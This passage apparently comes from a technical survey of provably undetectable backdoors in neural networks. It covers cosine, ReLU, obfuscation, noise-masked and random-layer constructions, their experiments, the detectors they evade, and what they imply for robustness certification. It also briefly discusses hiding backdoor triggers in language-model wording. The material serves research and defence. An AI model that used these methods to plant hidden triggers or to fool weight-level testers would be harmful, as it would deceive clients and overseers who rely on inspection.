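Adding the key shifts the phase of feature $i$ by $\langle g_i,k\rangle$. Suppose the phase was 0.1, which gives a cosine of 0.81, and the shift is 3.5. The new phase is 3.6, and its cosine is −0.81. The three whole turns have no effect, and the remaining half-turn reverses the sign. The shift differs from feature to feature, but since it is always a half-integer, every feature changes sign:

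| Last-layer weight | Phase | Cosine | Shift from the key | New cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 3.5 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.31 | −1.5 | 0.31 |
| −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.5 | −0.81 |

The weighted sum goes from 0.17 to −0.17, so the label flips. It would flip whatever the last-layer weights were, so the trainer doesn't have to tamper with them.

In practice, the shifts miss the half-integers slightly because the layers have some thickness. If each shift is off by at most $\tau$, the weighted sum can be off by an amount proportional to $\sqrt m\,\tau$, so an input whose sum was very close to zero might keep its label. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that sums are never that close to zero, and choose $\tau$ small enough for the flip to succeed. For inputs that violate this assumption, they suggest that the key holder use an ordinary attack, since these inputs are already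 next to the decision boundary.

The hardness of CLWE requires a key of length at least $2\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs that the key changes. To keep $n$ small, the trainer hides the pancakes in $n=d^{1/c}$ randomly chosen inputs of the $d$ inputs, where the trainer chooses the constant $c$, and uses ordinary Gaussian weights for the rest. If the classifier has a million inputs and $c$ is 3, the key changes 100 of them and has an ℓ2 length of 20, so a typical change is about 2.

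### What the theorem guarantees

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if lattice problems are hard in the worst case, then for any data and any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a backdoor of this kind that no efficient white-box tester can detect. Activating it changes at most about $d^{\varepsilon}$ coordinates of the input, with a total ℓ2 change of at most about $d^{\varepsilon}$. The client may train the last layer with any efficient method, including methods designed for certifiably robust linear classifiers, as long as it satisfies the assumption about sums near zero.

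The proof is short because the honest and cheating trainers do the same thing once they have their random weights. Suppose some tester could tell the finished classifiers apart. A cryptographer who received $m$ vectors of unknown origin could use them as the random weights, train the last layer as usual, and give the result to the tester. The answer would show whether the vectors were Gaussian or pancakes, which is assumed to be impossible to determine efficiently. The tester may see all the weights, the random constants and the training data, because the cryptographer has all of these and can provide them.

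Even if the bank required Snoogle to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, Snoogle could supply a valid proof and still deliver a backdoor. To prevent this, the bank would also have to check where the random numbers came from.

### A version with ReLUs

The 2022 paper also sketches a backdoor for a network that uses ReLUs instead of cosines. The network multiplies the input by random Gaussian weights, applies a ReLU to each result, averages them, and outputs the label +1 if the average exceeds a threshold. The cheating trainer draws the weights from a Gaussian distribution that has variance $1+\theta$ along a secret direction $\nu$ and variance 1 in every other direction. The secret direction is sparse, so it involves only a few of the input's coordinates. The key holder adds a multiple $\lambda\nu$ to the input, which makes the weighted sums vary more and raises the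 average of the ReLUs.

Telling such weights from ordinary ones is a form of Sparse PCA. PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the directions in which data varies most. Ordinary PCA fails here because the network has only about as many features as inputs. At that ratio, chance alone produces directions in which the measured variance is close to 4, so a secret direction with a true variance of 2 doesn't stand out. A tester with unlimited time could check every small group of inputs separately, but there are far too many groups for this to be practical.

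The belief that Sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people are friends. The largest group whose members are all friends with each other will have about 20 people. Someone then picks 40 people and makes them all friends with each other. The problem is to tell this network from one without the added group. Counting friends doesn't work, because each person has about 5,000, give or take 50, and the chosen 40 gain only about 20 each. Most researchers think no efficient method exists when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of people, here 100. Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler showed that if they are right, Sparse PCA is hard as well.

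The guarantee is weaker than the one for cosines. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. It may fall only as fast as some fixed inverse power of the network's size, so the backdoor doesn't quite meet the definition of computational indistinguishability. If the advantage were 0.01, a tester would learn almost nothing from one network but could probably catch a trainer who had planted backdoors in 10,000 networks.

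The network itself is also barely a classifier. For an input of length $L$, the average of the ReLUs is close to $0.40L$ whatever the input's direction, so the network mostly measures length. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that every normal input has length 1. With $\theta=1$ and $\lambda=1.5$, the averages are roughly:

| Input | Average of the ReLUs |
|---|---|
| Normal input | 0.40 |
| Normal input plus the key | 0.94 |
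| Normal input multiplied by 2.5, a change of the same size | 1.00 |

Anyone can multiply an input by 2.5, so the key is no help here. It does help if the client rescales every input to length 1 before classifying it, because multiplying the input then has no effect, while the key still raises the average to about 0.52. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise this construction and offer it to show that the approach is not limited to cosines.

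### A working implementation

The cosine backdoor seems not to have been implemented until 2026. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Michael Collins and colleagues built it in Python with two standard numerical libraries and no cryptographic software. The main difficulty was drawing weights from the pancake distribution, and they wrote two programs to do it.

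The first program draws ordinary Gaussian weights and keeps only those that fall close enough to a layer. It kept about 20% of its draws in the main test, and far fewer when the layers had to be thinner. The second program chooses a random layer and a position within it, then fills in the other directions with Gaussian numbers. It discards no draws and samples from the exact distribution.

The test classifier had 64 inputs and 1,200 features, and the key changed 10 of the inputs. It was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. At first the key flipped only 86.9% of labels, because the program had produced layers that were too thick. The permitted error $\tau$ was 0.1, which makes $\sqrt m\,\tau$ about 3.5, large enough to prevent many flips. Reducing $\tau$ to 0.001 raised the flip rate to 99.8% with the first program and 99.9% with the second.

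They then ran six statistical tests on the original version. A p-value below 0.05 would have counted as a sign of tampering.

| What the test examines | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the weights follow a Gaussian distribution (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | p = 0.394 |
| Whether the weights follow a Gaussian distribution (Shapiro–Wilk) | p = 0.178 |
| Directions in which the weights vary unusually much | None found |
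| The distribution of output scores | p = 0.081 |
| How often the classifier gives each label | p = 0.737 |
| The distribution of confidence margins | p = 0.306 |

The version with thinner layers also passed all six tests. Collins and colleagues repeated two of them, one on weights and one on outputs, for ten combinations of settings in which the key changed between 8% and 50% of the inputs. Neither test found a difference, and the results did not get worse as the key grew.

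These results show that the backdoor works and that simple statistics don't reveal it. They are weak evidence about whether a determined tester could find it, since none of the six tests searches for layers along an unknown direction. As a check, the researchers compared two clean classifiers and again found no difference. That rules out false alarms, but to show that the tests can detect anything, they would have had to run them on a backdoor known to be detectable.

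The classifier is also very small. Hardness proofs for CLWE describe what happens as the number of dimensions grows, and the researchers warn that their settings may not be cryptographically meaningful. Ordinary computers can solve many lattice problems with a few dozen dimensions, so someone might be able to recover a key that changes 10 of 64 inputs. The researchers also didn't run tests in which each query depends on earlier answers, or check whether the backdoor survives further training or added noise.

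### One backdoored input gives the key away

The key holder adds the same vector to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can find the key by subtracting one version from the other. If one customer shows a bank employee both versions of a loan application, the employee can get any other application approved. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness. Collins and colleagues point out that a bank that keeps records might notice the same offset in many unrelated applications, even without the original inputs.

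The input must also still make sense after the key changes it. The key shifts each number it changes by about 2, on a scale where inputs 0.5 apart count as unrelated. Real-valued measurements may allow this, but a shifted postcode or number of children could easily be nonsense.

Both constructions apply only to networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. Modern networks usually start from random weights and then train every layer, which could destroy the pattern. For a key of length 20, moving a feature's weights by 0.025 along the key's direction turns a half-integer shift into a whole number, so the feature no longer changes sign. Ordinary training may not push the weights in that direction, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not settle whether their backdoor would survive it. Eggen and colleagues consider both constructions mainly of theoretical interest because they use none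 of the learned features that make modern classifiers accurate.

### Attackers who do better without the key

A more fundamental objection is that the key may give its holder no real advantage. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa note that the 2022 paper does not analyse what an attacker can do without the key. They report that, for the cosine construction, such an attacker can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key holder. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation.

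The paper doesn't describe the attack, but the similarity formula for random features suggests why one exists. At an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, the similarity between two inputs is only 0.007, so their features are almost unrelated, and the label at the new point should be about equally likely to change or stay the same. An outsider could change one input number by 0.5, run the classifier, and try a different number if the label stayed the same. This should take about two attempts, and the change is smaller than the key, which always has a length of more than 2 and usually changes many numbers.

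Collins and colleagues' experiment supports this. When they added a random fake key instead of the real one, 48.9% of labels flipped. They interpret this as chance and as evidence that the backdoor responds only to its own key. But it also means that random changes fool the classifier about half the time, even without a backdoor. In the image networks of Szegedy and colleagues, by contrast, random noise had almost no effect.

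Goldwasser and colleagues had claimed the opposite, that their backdoor needs a far smaller change than natural adversarial examples do. But their $\sqrt d$ estimate for natural examples comes from geometric theorems that give only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The nearest one can be much closer, as it seems to be for random Fourier features. The comparison also depends on the norm, since $\sqrt d$ is a number of changed inputs. In the ℓ2 norm, the corresponding limit for evenly spread images is about 1, which is less than the length of the key.

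The 2022 paper also cites theory and experiments suggesting that networks with random hidden layers resist adversarial attacks. That may be true of other random networks, or of smaller changes to the input. It seems unlikely to be true of this network when the input changes as much as the key requires, because training adjusts only the last layer and the scrambling happens before it.

None of this affects the proof that the backdoor is undetectable. The key holder also keeps one practical advantage, because the same change works on nearly every input at the first attempt, without a copy of the classifier to experiment on. Snoogle could send all its customers the same instructions, while an outsider would need access to the bank's classifier and a separate search for each customer.

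## 2024 to 2026: undetectable backdoors in deep networks

The signature backdoor of 2022 works in any classifier but is visible in the weights. The backdoors hidden in random weights need a network with a single hidden layer. Four groups have since tried to hide a backdoor from someone who can read all the weights of a deep network. Kalavasis, Sotiraki et al. (2024) scramble the whole network in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. In May 2026, Choudhary et al. and Eggen et al. published attacks on trained image classifiers. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa published *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

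| Construction | Networks | Is undetectability proved? | Testers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, if honest trainers also obfuscate | Yes | All efficient testers |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers, compared with copies that have noise in their weights | Yes | All efficient testers, with a weaker bound |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | No, conjectured | Testers who can't train a clean network themselves |
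| Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and two other restrictions | Yes | All testers, but their advantage is only small |

### Obfuscating every network

In 2022 there were two obstacles to hiding a backdoor with indistinguishability obfuscation. Honest training doesn't produce obfuscated programs. This kind of obfuscation also disguises only differences between programs that compute the same function, and a backdoor changes the function.

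Kalavasis and colleagues remove the first obstacle by assuming that an honest trainer obfuscates its network. The trainer may train the network in any way, but then converts it into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. They argue that companies have good reason to do this because it would protect their designs and training data, much as Microsoft distributes Office without its source code.

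They overcome the second obstacle with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. The cheating trainer adds a branch to the circuit. The branch takes over the output only if the input contains a seed that the generator turns into a particular target string. Suppose seeds have 128 bits and targets have 256. The proof compares three circuits:

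- The clean circuit has no extra branch.
- The dummy circuit has the branch, but its target is a random string. There are $2^{256}$ possible targets and only $2^{128}$ seeds, so the chance that any seed produces this target is at most about $3\times10^{-39}$.
- The backdoored circuit has the branch, and the trainer made its target from a secret seed.

The dummy circuit's branch almost certainly can never run, so the dummy computes the same function as the clean circuit, and obfuscation hides the difference between the two. The dummy and backdoored circuits differ only in whether the target is random or generated, which no efficient test can determine. An efficient test therefore can't tell the clean circuit from the backdoored one.

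The seed is the same for every input, so anyone who saw one backdoored input could reuse the seed. To prevent this, the branch also checks a digital signature of the rest of the input, as in the 2022 construction. The key holder writes the seed and the signature into the least significant digits, and the change to each number can be as small as the trainer likes. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build such obfuscation from well-studied assumptions.

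The theorem's weakness is that even the honest trainer's network is obfuscated. A client who reads the weights of an obfuscated network learns roughly what they could have learned by querying it, so white-box access adds little even when the trainer is honest. A bank could refuse obfuscated networks, and the theorem would then be of no use to Snoogle. The computation required is also a problem. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa describe obfuscation of this kind as far from practical.

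The same method extends to language models, but text has no least significant digits, so the key holder has to hide the seed in the wording, for instance in a pattern of deliberate typos. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable way of hiding messages exists, and this version lacks non-replicability. Also in 2024, Andis Draguns and others built cryptographic routines into transformer language models so that no efficient attacker can find an input that activates the backdoor, even with the weights. However, Eggen and colleagues point out that this backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable.

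### Hiding a signal under noise

Choudhary and colleagues start with an ordinary trained image classifier and alter only its last layers, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features. The trigger is a fixed change to the pixels that shifts these features in a secret direction, and the altered weights ensure that this shift changes the score of a chosen label. The direction is sparse, meaning it involves only a few of the features.

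Proving that a backdoor is undetectable requires knowing how a clean network's weights are distributed, and nobody knows this for trained networks. Choudhary and colleagues avoid this problem by adding Gaussian noise to some of the trained weights and treating the result as the clean reference. The backdoored network has noise added to the same weights, plus the secret signal. A tester who subtracts the original weights is left with either plain Gaussian noise or noise with extra variance in one sparse direction. Telling these apart is the Sparse PCA problem, on which the 2022 ReLU backdoor also relies.

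The proof works like the one for the 2022 cosine backdoor. Someone with a Sparse PCA problem could scale its vectors, add them to the trained weights and use a successful detector to solve it. If the attacker alters several layers, the detector's possible advantages add up, so three layers allow at most three times the advantage of one. As with the 2022 ReLU backdoor, the advantage shrinks as the layers get wider but isn't negligible.

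They tested the attack on three types of network and three datasets, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The last column shows how often the trigger still worked after 20 rounds of fine-tuning on a small set of clean images.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Trigger success | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
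| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

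The paper's summary gives the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 1.5 to 8.5 points, but the table lists losses of 6.1, 8.5 and 0.2. Noise alone never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The larger losses matter for the proof as well as for the bank, because a tester who knew that the original ResNet-18 was 86.8% accurate could usually pick out the backdoored version by measuring its accuracy. The theorem rules out such a test only in the limit of very wide layers, and these ResNet-18 networks are evidently far from that limit. The vision transformers fit the theory much better.

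### Three detectors and a mean advantage of 0.12

Choudhary and colleagues ran three detectors on ten pairs of networks for each of the nine combinations. One network in each pair had the backdoor and the other had only the noise. Neural Cleanse had a mean advantage of 0.14. FeatureRE, which looks for a trigger among a network's internal features, had 0.01, and UNICORN, which searches both the inputs and the features, had 0.21. The overall mean was 0.12.

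These averages ignore the sign of each difference, so pure guessing would also give a positive number. A detector that flagged a third of all networks at random would average about 0.17 with ten pairs. Adding up the pairs gives a clearer picture:

| Detector | Backdoored networks flagged | Clean references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
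| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE did no better than chance at detecting the backdoors. FeatureRE mostly flagged either every network of a given type or none. UNICORN may have found a real difference, but it missed more than two-thirds of them, so a client couldn't rely on it.

### Is a network with added noise a fair comparison?

Eggen and colleagues object that the clean reference is a copy of the original network with noise in its weights, rather than the original itself, and that normal training wouldn't produce such a copy. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the noise doesn't change the network's answers, so the reference has no backdoor and a sound detector must pass it. A detector that can't distinguish the backdoored network from the reference must then pass both or reject both.

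This argument is good if the client wants to know only whether the network has a backdoor, but weaker if the client can also ask whether the network came from the agreed training procedure. An honest trainer has no reason to add noise, so a client who could detect the noise could reject every network that had it without rejecting any from honest trainers. The proof doesn't address whether anyone can detect the noise without the original weights. The claim that the noise changes nothing is only approximately true. In the experiments, the reference and the original gave the same label to between 97.17% and 99.97% of images, depending on the network and dataset.

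The trigger may change each pixel by up to 24/255. Networks with ordinary training usually lose all their robust accuracy at 8/255, so an outsider with the weights could probably fool these classifiers with a third of that change and without the key. The key holder's advantage is convenience, since one trigger works on most images and requires no access to the classifier once it is in use. But anyone who sees an image with and without the trigger can copy the trigger.

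### Using directions the network already has

Eggen and colleagues look for a backdoor that adds no new components to the network. A network that can tell ships from trucks must have some internal direction along which the two differ. The attacker finds such a direction in the trained network and strengthens the response to it, then computes a change to an image of a ship that pushes its classification towards "truck". The backdoored network has the same design as a clean one and differs only in the weights of its output layer.

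They tested 16 pairs of classes on two types of network, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. The table shows six of the pairs. "Trigger success" is the share of triggered images from the first class that the network labels as the second class.

| Network | Classes | Trigger success, clean | Trigger success, backdoored | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
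| ResNet18 | Basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| ResNet18 | Ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| ResNet18 | Background to debris (tissue) | 53% | 85% | 93% | 84% |
| Vision transformer | Basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | Car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Vision transformer | Fat to background (tissue) | 96% | 100% | 94% | 94% |

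In 9 of the 16 pairs, the trigger also succeeded more than half the time on a clean network. The backdoor added between 4 and 89 percentage points to the success rate. Where it added little, the attack is hardly different from an ordinary adversarial example, but in the blood cell rows the altered weights clearly account for most of the attack's success.

Neural Cleanse found none of the 16 backdoors. Eggen and colleagues also tried to disable them by removing little-used weights, limiting the largest weights and adding noise to the weights. They stopped when accuracy had fallen by 5%. Most triggers still worked most of the time, although limiting the weights cut one success rate from 88% to 35%.

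Nobody has proved that this backdoor is undetectable. The 2022 proof requires a random secret direction and Gaussian weights, but here the direction separates two known classes, so a tester can estimate it, and the weights follow whatever distribution training produces. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can reliably tell a strengthened direction from one that training made strong. They say a proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which doesn't exist. They also assume that the tester can't train clean networks for comparison, for lack of data, expertise or computing power. But under the definition of white-box undetectability, the tester has the training data and can run any efficient procedure. A bank that could train even a few networks of its own would fall outside the conjecture.

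### Distant inputs with nearly equal outputs

The adversarial examples discussed so far are small changes to an input that cause a large change in the output. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa study the reverse, called invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a large change to the input leaves the output almost the same. These can also do harm, because many systems use a network to turn each image into a list of numbers and treat two images as a match if their lists are close. An attacker who can alter an image heavily while barely changing its list could create false matches or evade a system meant to detect changes.

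Their result covers networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the $n$ input numbers by random Gaussian weights to give a shorter list of $m$ numbers. Training never changes these weights.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. Inputs to these layers that are close together must give outputs that are close together, and inputs that are far apart must give outputs that are far apart.
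- The network's inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as brightness levels from 0 to 255.

Random layers that map the input to fewer numbers are a standard tool because they approximately preserve distances between data points. The trainer picks a secret pattern $z$ of $n$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and draws the random weights so that $z$ almost cancels out in every unit of the first layer. Adding $z$ to any input then barely affects the first layer's output, and the later layers keep the effect small.

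The restriction to whole numbers is essential. Because $m$ is smaller than $n$, ordinary algebra quickly finds fractional changes that cancel exactly, but finding whole-number changes that nearly cancel is hard if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. The proof also needs the constraint on later layers, which guarantees that if two inputs have nearly equal final outputs, their first-layer outputs were nearly equal too. But this constraint rules out ordinary ReLUs, which turn all negative numbers into zero, and any later layer that shortens its input. A network that ends in ten class scores would usually need a layer that shortens its input, so the theorem applies more naturally to networks that produce long lists of numbers for comparison than to classifiers.

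### Statistical undetectability

The other proofs in this line of work cover only efficient testers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa instead bound the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks, which is the largest advantage that any tester could have, even with unlimited time. If $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the probability densities of honest and backdoored weights, the distance is

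$$\frac12\int|\rho_1(x)-\rho_0(x)|\,dx$$

They prove that it is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. It can be so small because there are $2^n$ patterns of +1 and −1, and if the later layers receive few enough numbers, many of these patterns nearly cancel by chance in an honest network too. Planting one more hardly changes anything. An honest network therefore has the same weakness, but nobody knows a pattern that exploits it.

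This guarantee is stronger than computational undetectability in that it holds against testers with unlimited time, but weaker in that the advantage it allows is small instead of negligible. The paper also gives a quick test that achieves roughly this advantage. The test adds up the squares of all the first layer's weights, because planting the pattern makes the total slightly smaller on average. With a million inputs and $m=1{,}000$, the total is about a billion, the planted pattern lowers it by about 1,000, and chance alone moves it by about 45,000. As with the ReLU backdoor, the test threatens only a trainer who plants patterns in a great many networks.

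### Backdoor strength

Against the 2022 cosine backdoor, an outsider can do better than the key holder. To show that theirs is different, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa measure a backdoor's strength by the ratio

$$\frac{\text{smallest output difference an efficient outsider can find}}{\text{largest output difference between }x\text{ and }x+z}$$

The outsider may choose any two different inputs and can read all the weights, while the key has to work for every input $x$. A ratio above 1 means that the key gives its holder something no efficient outsider has. The main theorem states that the new backdoor's strength is at least about

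$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\beta$ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The advantage grows exponentially with $n/m$, the factor by which the first layer shortens the input.

As an example, they take $m=\sqrt n$ and $n^{1/4}$ layers, and show that the strength is then exponential in $\sqrt n$. With a million inputs, the first layer has 1,000 units and there are about 32 layers. The numerator is $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. The later layers can reduce the strength by a factor of up to about $10^{209}$ under the limits they set, and the other terms can reduce it by about $10^{6}$. That leaves a strength of more than $10^{85}$, ignoring constant factors.

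The experiments are much smaller. They used a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, with 784 inputs and 256 units in the first layer, to produce lists of numbers for comparing pictures of clothes. A simple classifier that used these lists was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. With the key, the lists for an original and an altered picture were much closer than those for two pictures of the same kind of clothing. But with $n/m$ at about 3, the numerator in the theorem is only about 8 and $\sqrt{nm}$ is 448, so the theorem guarantees no advantage for a network of this size.

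They also tested how well outsiders could do against a single random layer with 100 inputs, measuring how close to zero each change brought the layer's output.

| Units in the layer | With the key | Best of three search methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.03 |
| 20 | $2.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.09 |
| 30 | $3.3\times10^{-10}$ | 0.13 |

The key did 190 million to 390 million times better than the best search, a strength the paper describes as roughly a billion. A fourth method, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, did recover the key in smaller tests when the trainer made the cancellation too exact.

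These backdoors are stronger than the theorem allows. An honest layer of this size would almost never contain a pattern that cancels to ten decimal places, so a tester with unlimited time could recognise the backdoor by trying every pattern. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa acknowledge this and think it plausible that efficient testers would still fail, but they do not prove it. So far, the theory gives both great strength and statistical undetectability only for networks much larger than those in the experiments.

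A very high strength may also matter less in practice than it sounds. An outsider can find fractional changes that cancel exactly and round them to whole numbers. If the changes are around 50 brightness levels, the rounding errors are only about 0.3, so the first layer's output should move less than a hundredth as far as it would for a typical change of that size. That might already fool a system that accepts approximate matches. The key gives a clear advantage only where two outputs must agree far more closely than that.

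One such use is proving who trained a network. The trainer reveals $z$, and anyone can check with two queries that the network gives nearly the same output for $z$ as for an all-zeros input. No impostor could efficiently produce such a $z$. Revealing $z$ lets everyone else use it too, so Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa suggest that a trainer who wants to prove ownership repeatedly could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the trainer knows $z$ without disclosing it.

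## What undetectable backdoors imply for certifying robustness

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues argued that if a training method always produces robust classifiers but has an undetectable backdoor, no efficient verifier can tell those classifiers from tampered ones that have an adversarial example near every input. The argument would apply to any future robust training method that has such a backdoor. It is far from clear that any robust training method has a backdoor that stays undetectable to testers who can read the weights.

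### How much an efficient verifier can certify

A verifier can play the guessing game by answering "honest" when it certifies a classifier and "tampered" when it doesn't. Its advantage is the share of honest classifiers it certifies minus the share of backdoored ones. No efficient tester can have a larger advantage than the backdoor allows, so

$$\Pr[\text{certifies}\mid\text{honest}]\;\le\;\Pr[\text{certifies}\mid\text{backdoored}]+\text{largest advantage}$$

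Suppose an efficient verifier wrongly certifies at most 0.1% of backdoored classifiers, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish backdoored classifiers from honest ones with an advantage above 1%. The verifier can then certify at most 1.1% of honest classifiers, so it must reject at least 98.9% of them even though they are perfectly robust. A verifier that certified 90% of honest classifiers would also certify at least 89% of backdoored ones.

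The same argument applies to verifiers for real networks, which certify one input at a time. The tester draws a random test image and requests a certificate that covers the backdoor's perturbation budget. If the backdoor works from every image, any such certificate for a backdoored classifier would be false, so a sound verifier never gives one. The tester's advantage is therefore the share of images the verifier certifies at that budget on honestly trained classifiers. If the backdoor is undetectable, that share must be close to zero.

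### Running the argument backwards

Suppose an efficient, sound verifier certifies 60% of the honest classifiers from some training method. It certifies none that have a backdoor within the certified radius, so it distinguishes honest classifiers from these backdoored ones with an advantage of at least 0.60. No backdoor within that radius can then be undetectable for that method. Working certificates are consistent with the 2022 claim because the claim assumes an undetectable backdoor, and a method whose classifiers often get certificates doesn't meet that assumption.

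The best certified CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 66.04%. The signature backdoor changes each pixel value by at most 1/255. If Snoogle added it to this network, every image would have an adversarial example within the budget, and certified accuracy would fall to zero. The verifier would fail to certify any image, but it would not find the backdoor, since producing a backdoored image means forging a signature. An honest network with 66.04% certified accuracy fails on ten random images in a row about once in 49,000 attempts, so after ten straight failures the client could confidently reject the tampered network.

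This protection doesn't extend to triggers that change the input by more than the certified radius. The trigger that Choudhary and colleagues used on image classifiers can change each pixel by up to 24/255, far beyond the usual certified radii. A backdoor also doesn't have to work on every input. If it works on 30% of images, a sound verifier could still certify up to 70%, so Snoogle might be able to restrict the backdoor to images that the verifier would have failed to certify anyway.

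The client also has to insist on a training method that produces certifiable networks, which lowers accuracy. The network above is about 16 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best undefended one. De Palma's verifier could certify almost no images for an ordinary adversarially trained network. That leaves open the possibility of an undetectable backdoor in adversarial training, although it doesn't show that anyone can build one.

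### Slow verifiers and proofs from the trainer

The 2022 claim covers only efficient verifiers. With unlimited time, a complete verifier could check every possible signature and find some that change the label. This is impractical, because checking $2^{128}$ signatures at $10^{18}$ per second would take about ten trillion years. The claim also doesn't rule out a verifier that is slow in the worst case but finishes quickly on the network in question, as branch and bound often does.

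The older proof that verification is NP-complete shows that some networks are hard to verify, but these could all be unusual ones that no client would ever receive. The 2022 result shows that an undetectable backdoor would let a trainer produce hard cases deliberately and make them look like ordinary networks.

The trainer, rather than the client, could do the slow work of proving robustness. Undetectability is defined by comparing classifiers without any supporting documents, but a client could require the trainer to supply a proof of robustness for each image on an agreed list, in a form that a simple program can check. Producing these proofs might take an honest trainer weeks of computing time, but no trainer could prove robustness for an image where the classifier lacks it. The organisers of the verification competition already want verifiers to output checkable proofs. The drawbacks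 are that such proofs can be enormous and each covers only the neighbourhood of one image.

### Which constructions meet the premise

A backdoor blocks certification only if it is undetectable to a tester with the same access as the verifier and the honest classifiers are robust at the radius where the backdoor works. If the honest classifiers aren't robust at that radius, the verifier is right to refuse to certify them.

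| Backdoor | Testers it withstands | Are honest classifiers robust at that radius? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, 2022 | Efficient testers who can only query | Yes, if the training method makes them so |
| Cosine network, 2022 | Efficient testers who read the weights | Probably not |
| ReLU network, 2022 | The same, with a weaker bound | Not if attackers may change every input number |
| Obfuscated network, 2024 | Efficient testers who read the weights | Yes, if they were robust before obfuscation |
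| Signal hidden under noise, 2026 | The same, with a weaker bound | Probably not |
| Random first layer, 2026 | All testers, with a small advantage | No, they share the weakness |

The signature backdoor is undetectable only to verifiers that can't read the weights. Such a verifier could hardly certify robustness even without a backdoor, because it can't rule out a strange answer at an input it hasn't tried. Randomised smoothing also uses only queries, but it certifies the smoothed classifier instead of the one the trainer delivered. Measuring robust accuracy with PGD or AutoAttack won't reveal the backdoor even to someone who has the weights, because the attack would have to forge a signature to find it.

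Testers can't detect the cosine backdoor even by reading the weights, but the honest classifiers it imitates are probably not robust either, since people without the key can apparently flip labels with a smaller change to the input than the key makes. Training the last layer with a certifiably robust method wouldn't help, because the change scrambles the features before they reach that layer. The proof of undetectability still holds, but for this network it doesn't block any robustness certificate that an honest classifier would qualify for.

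The 2022 ReLU network has a similar problem. Suppose the client rescales every input to length 1, and the network has as many hidden units as input coordinates. A change of length 1.5 along the key raises the network's average from 0.40 to about 0.52. An outsider who reads the weights can raise it to about 0.95 by moving the input the same distance along the sum of all the units' weight vectors. The key holder keeps an advantage only if the budget also limits how many coordinates may change.

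A tester with unlimited time could search every nearby input and so determine whether a classifier is robust. If every backdoored classifier is vulnerable, and this tester's advantage at telling backdoored classifiers from honest ones is at most 5%, then at least 95% of honest classifiers must be vulnerable too. This contradicts the premise that honest classifiers are robust. A proof that robust and vulnerable classifiers look alike therefore has to rely on limits to the tester's computing time.

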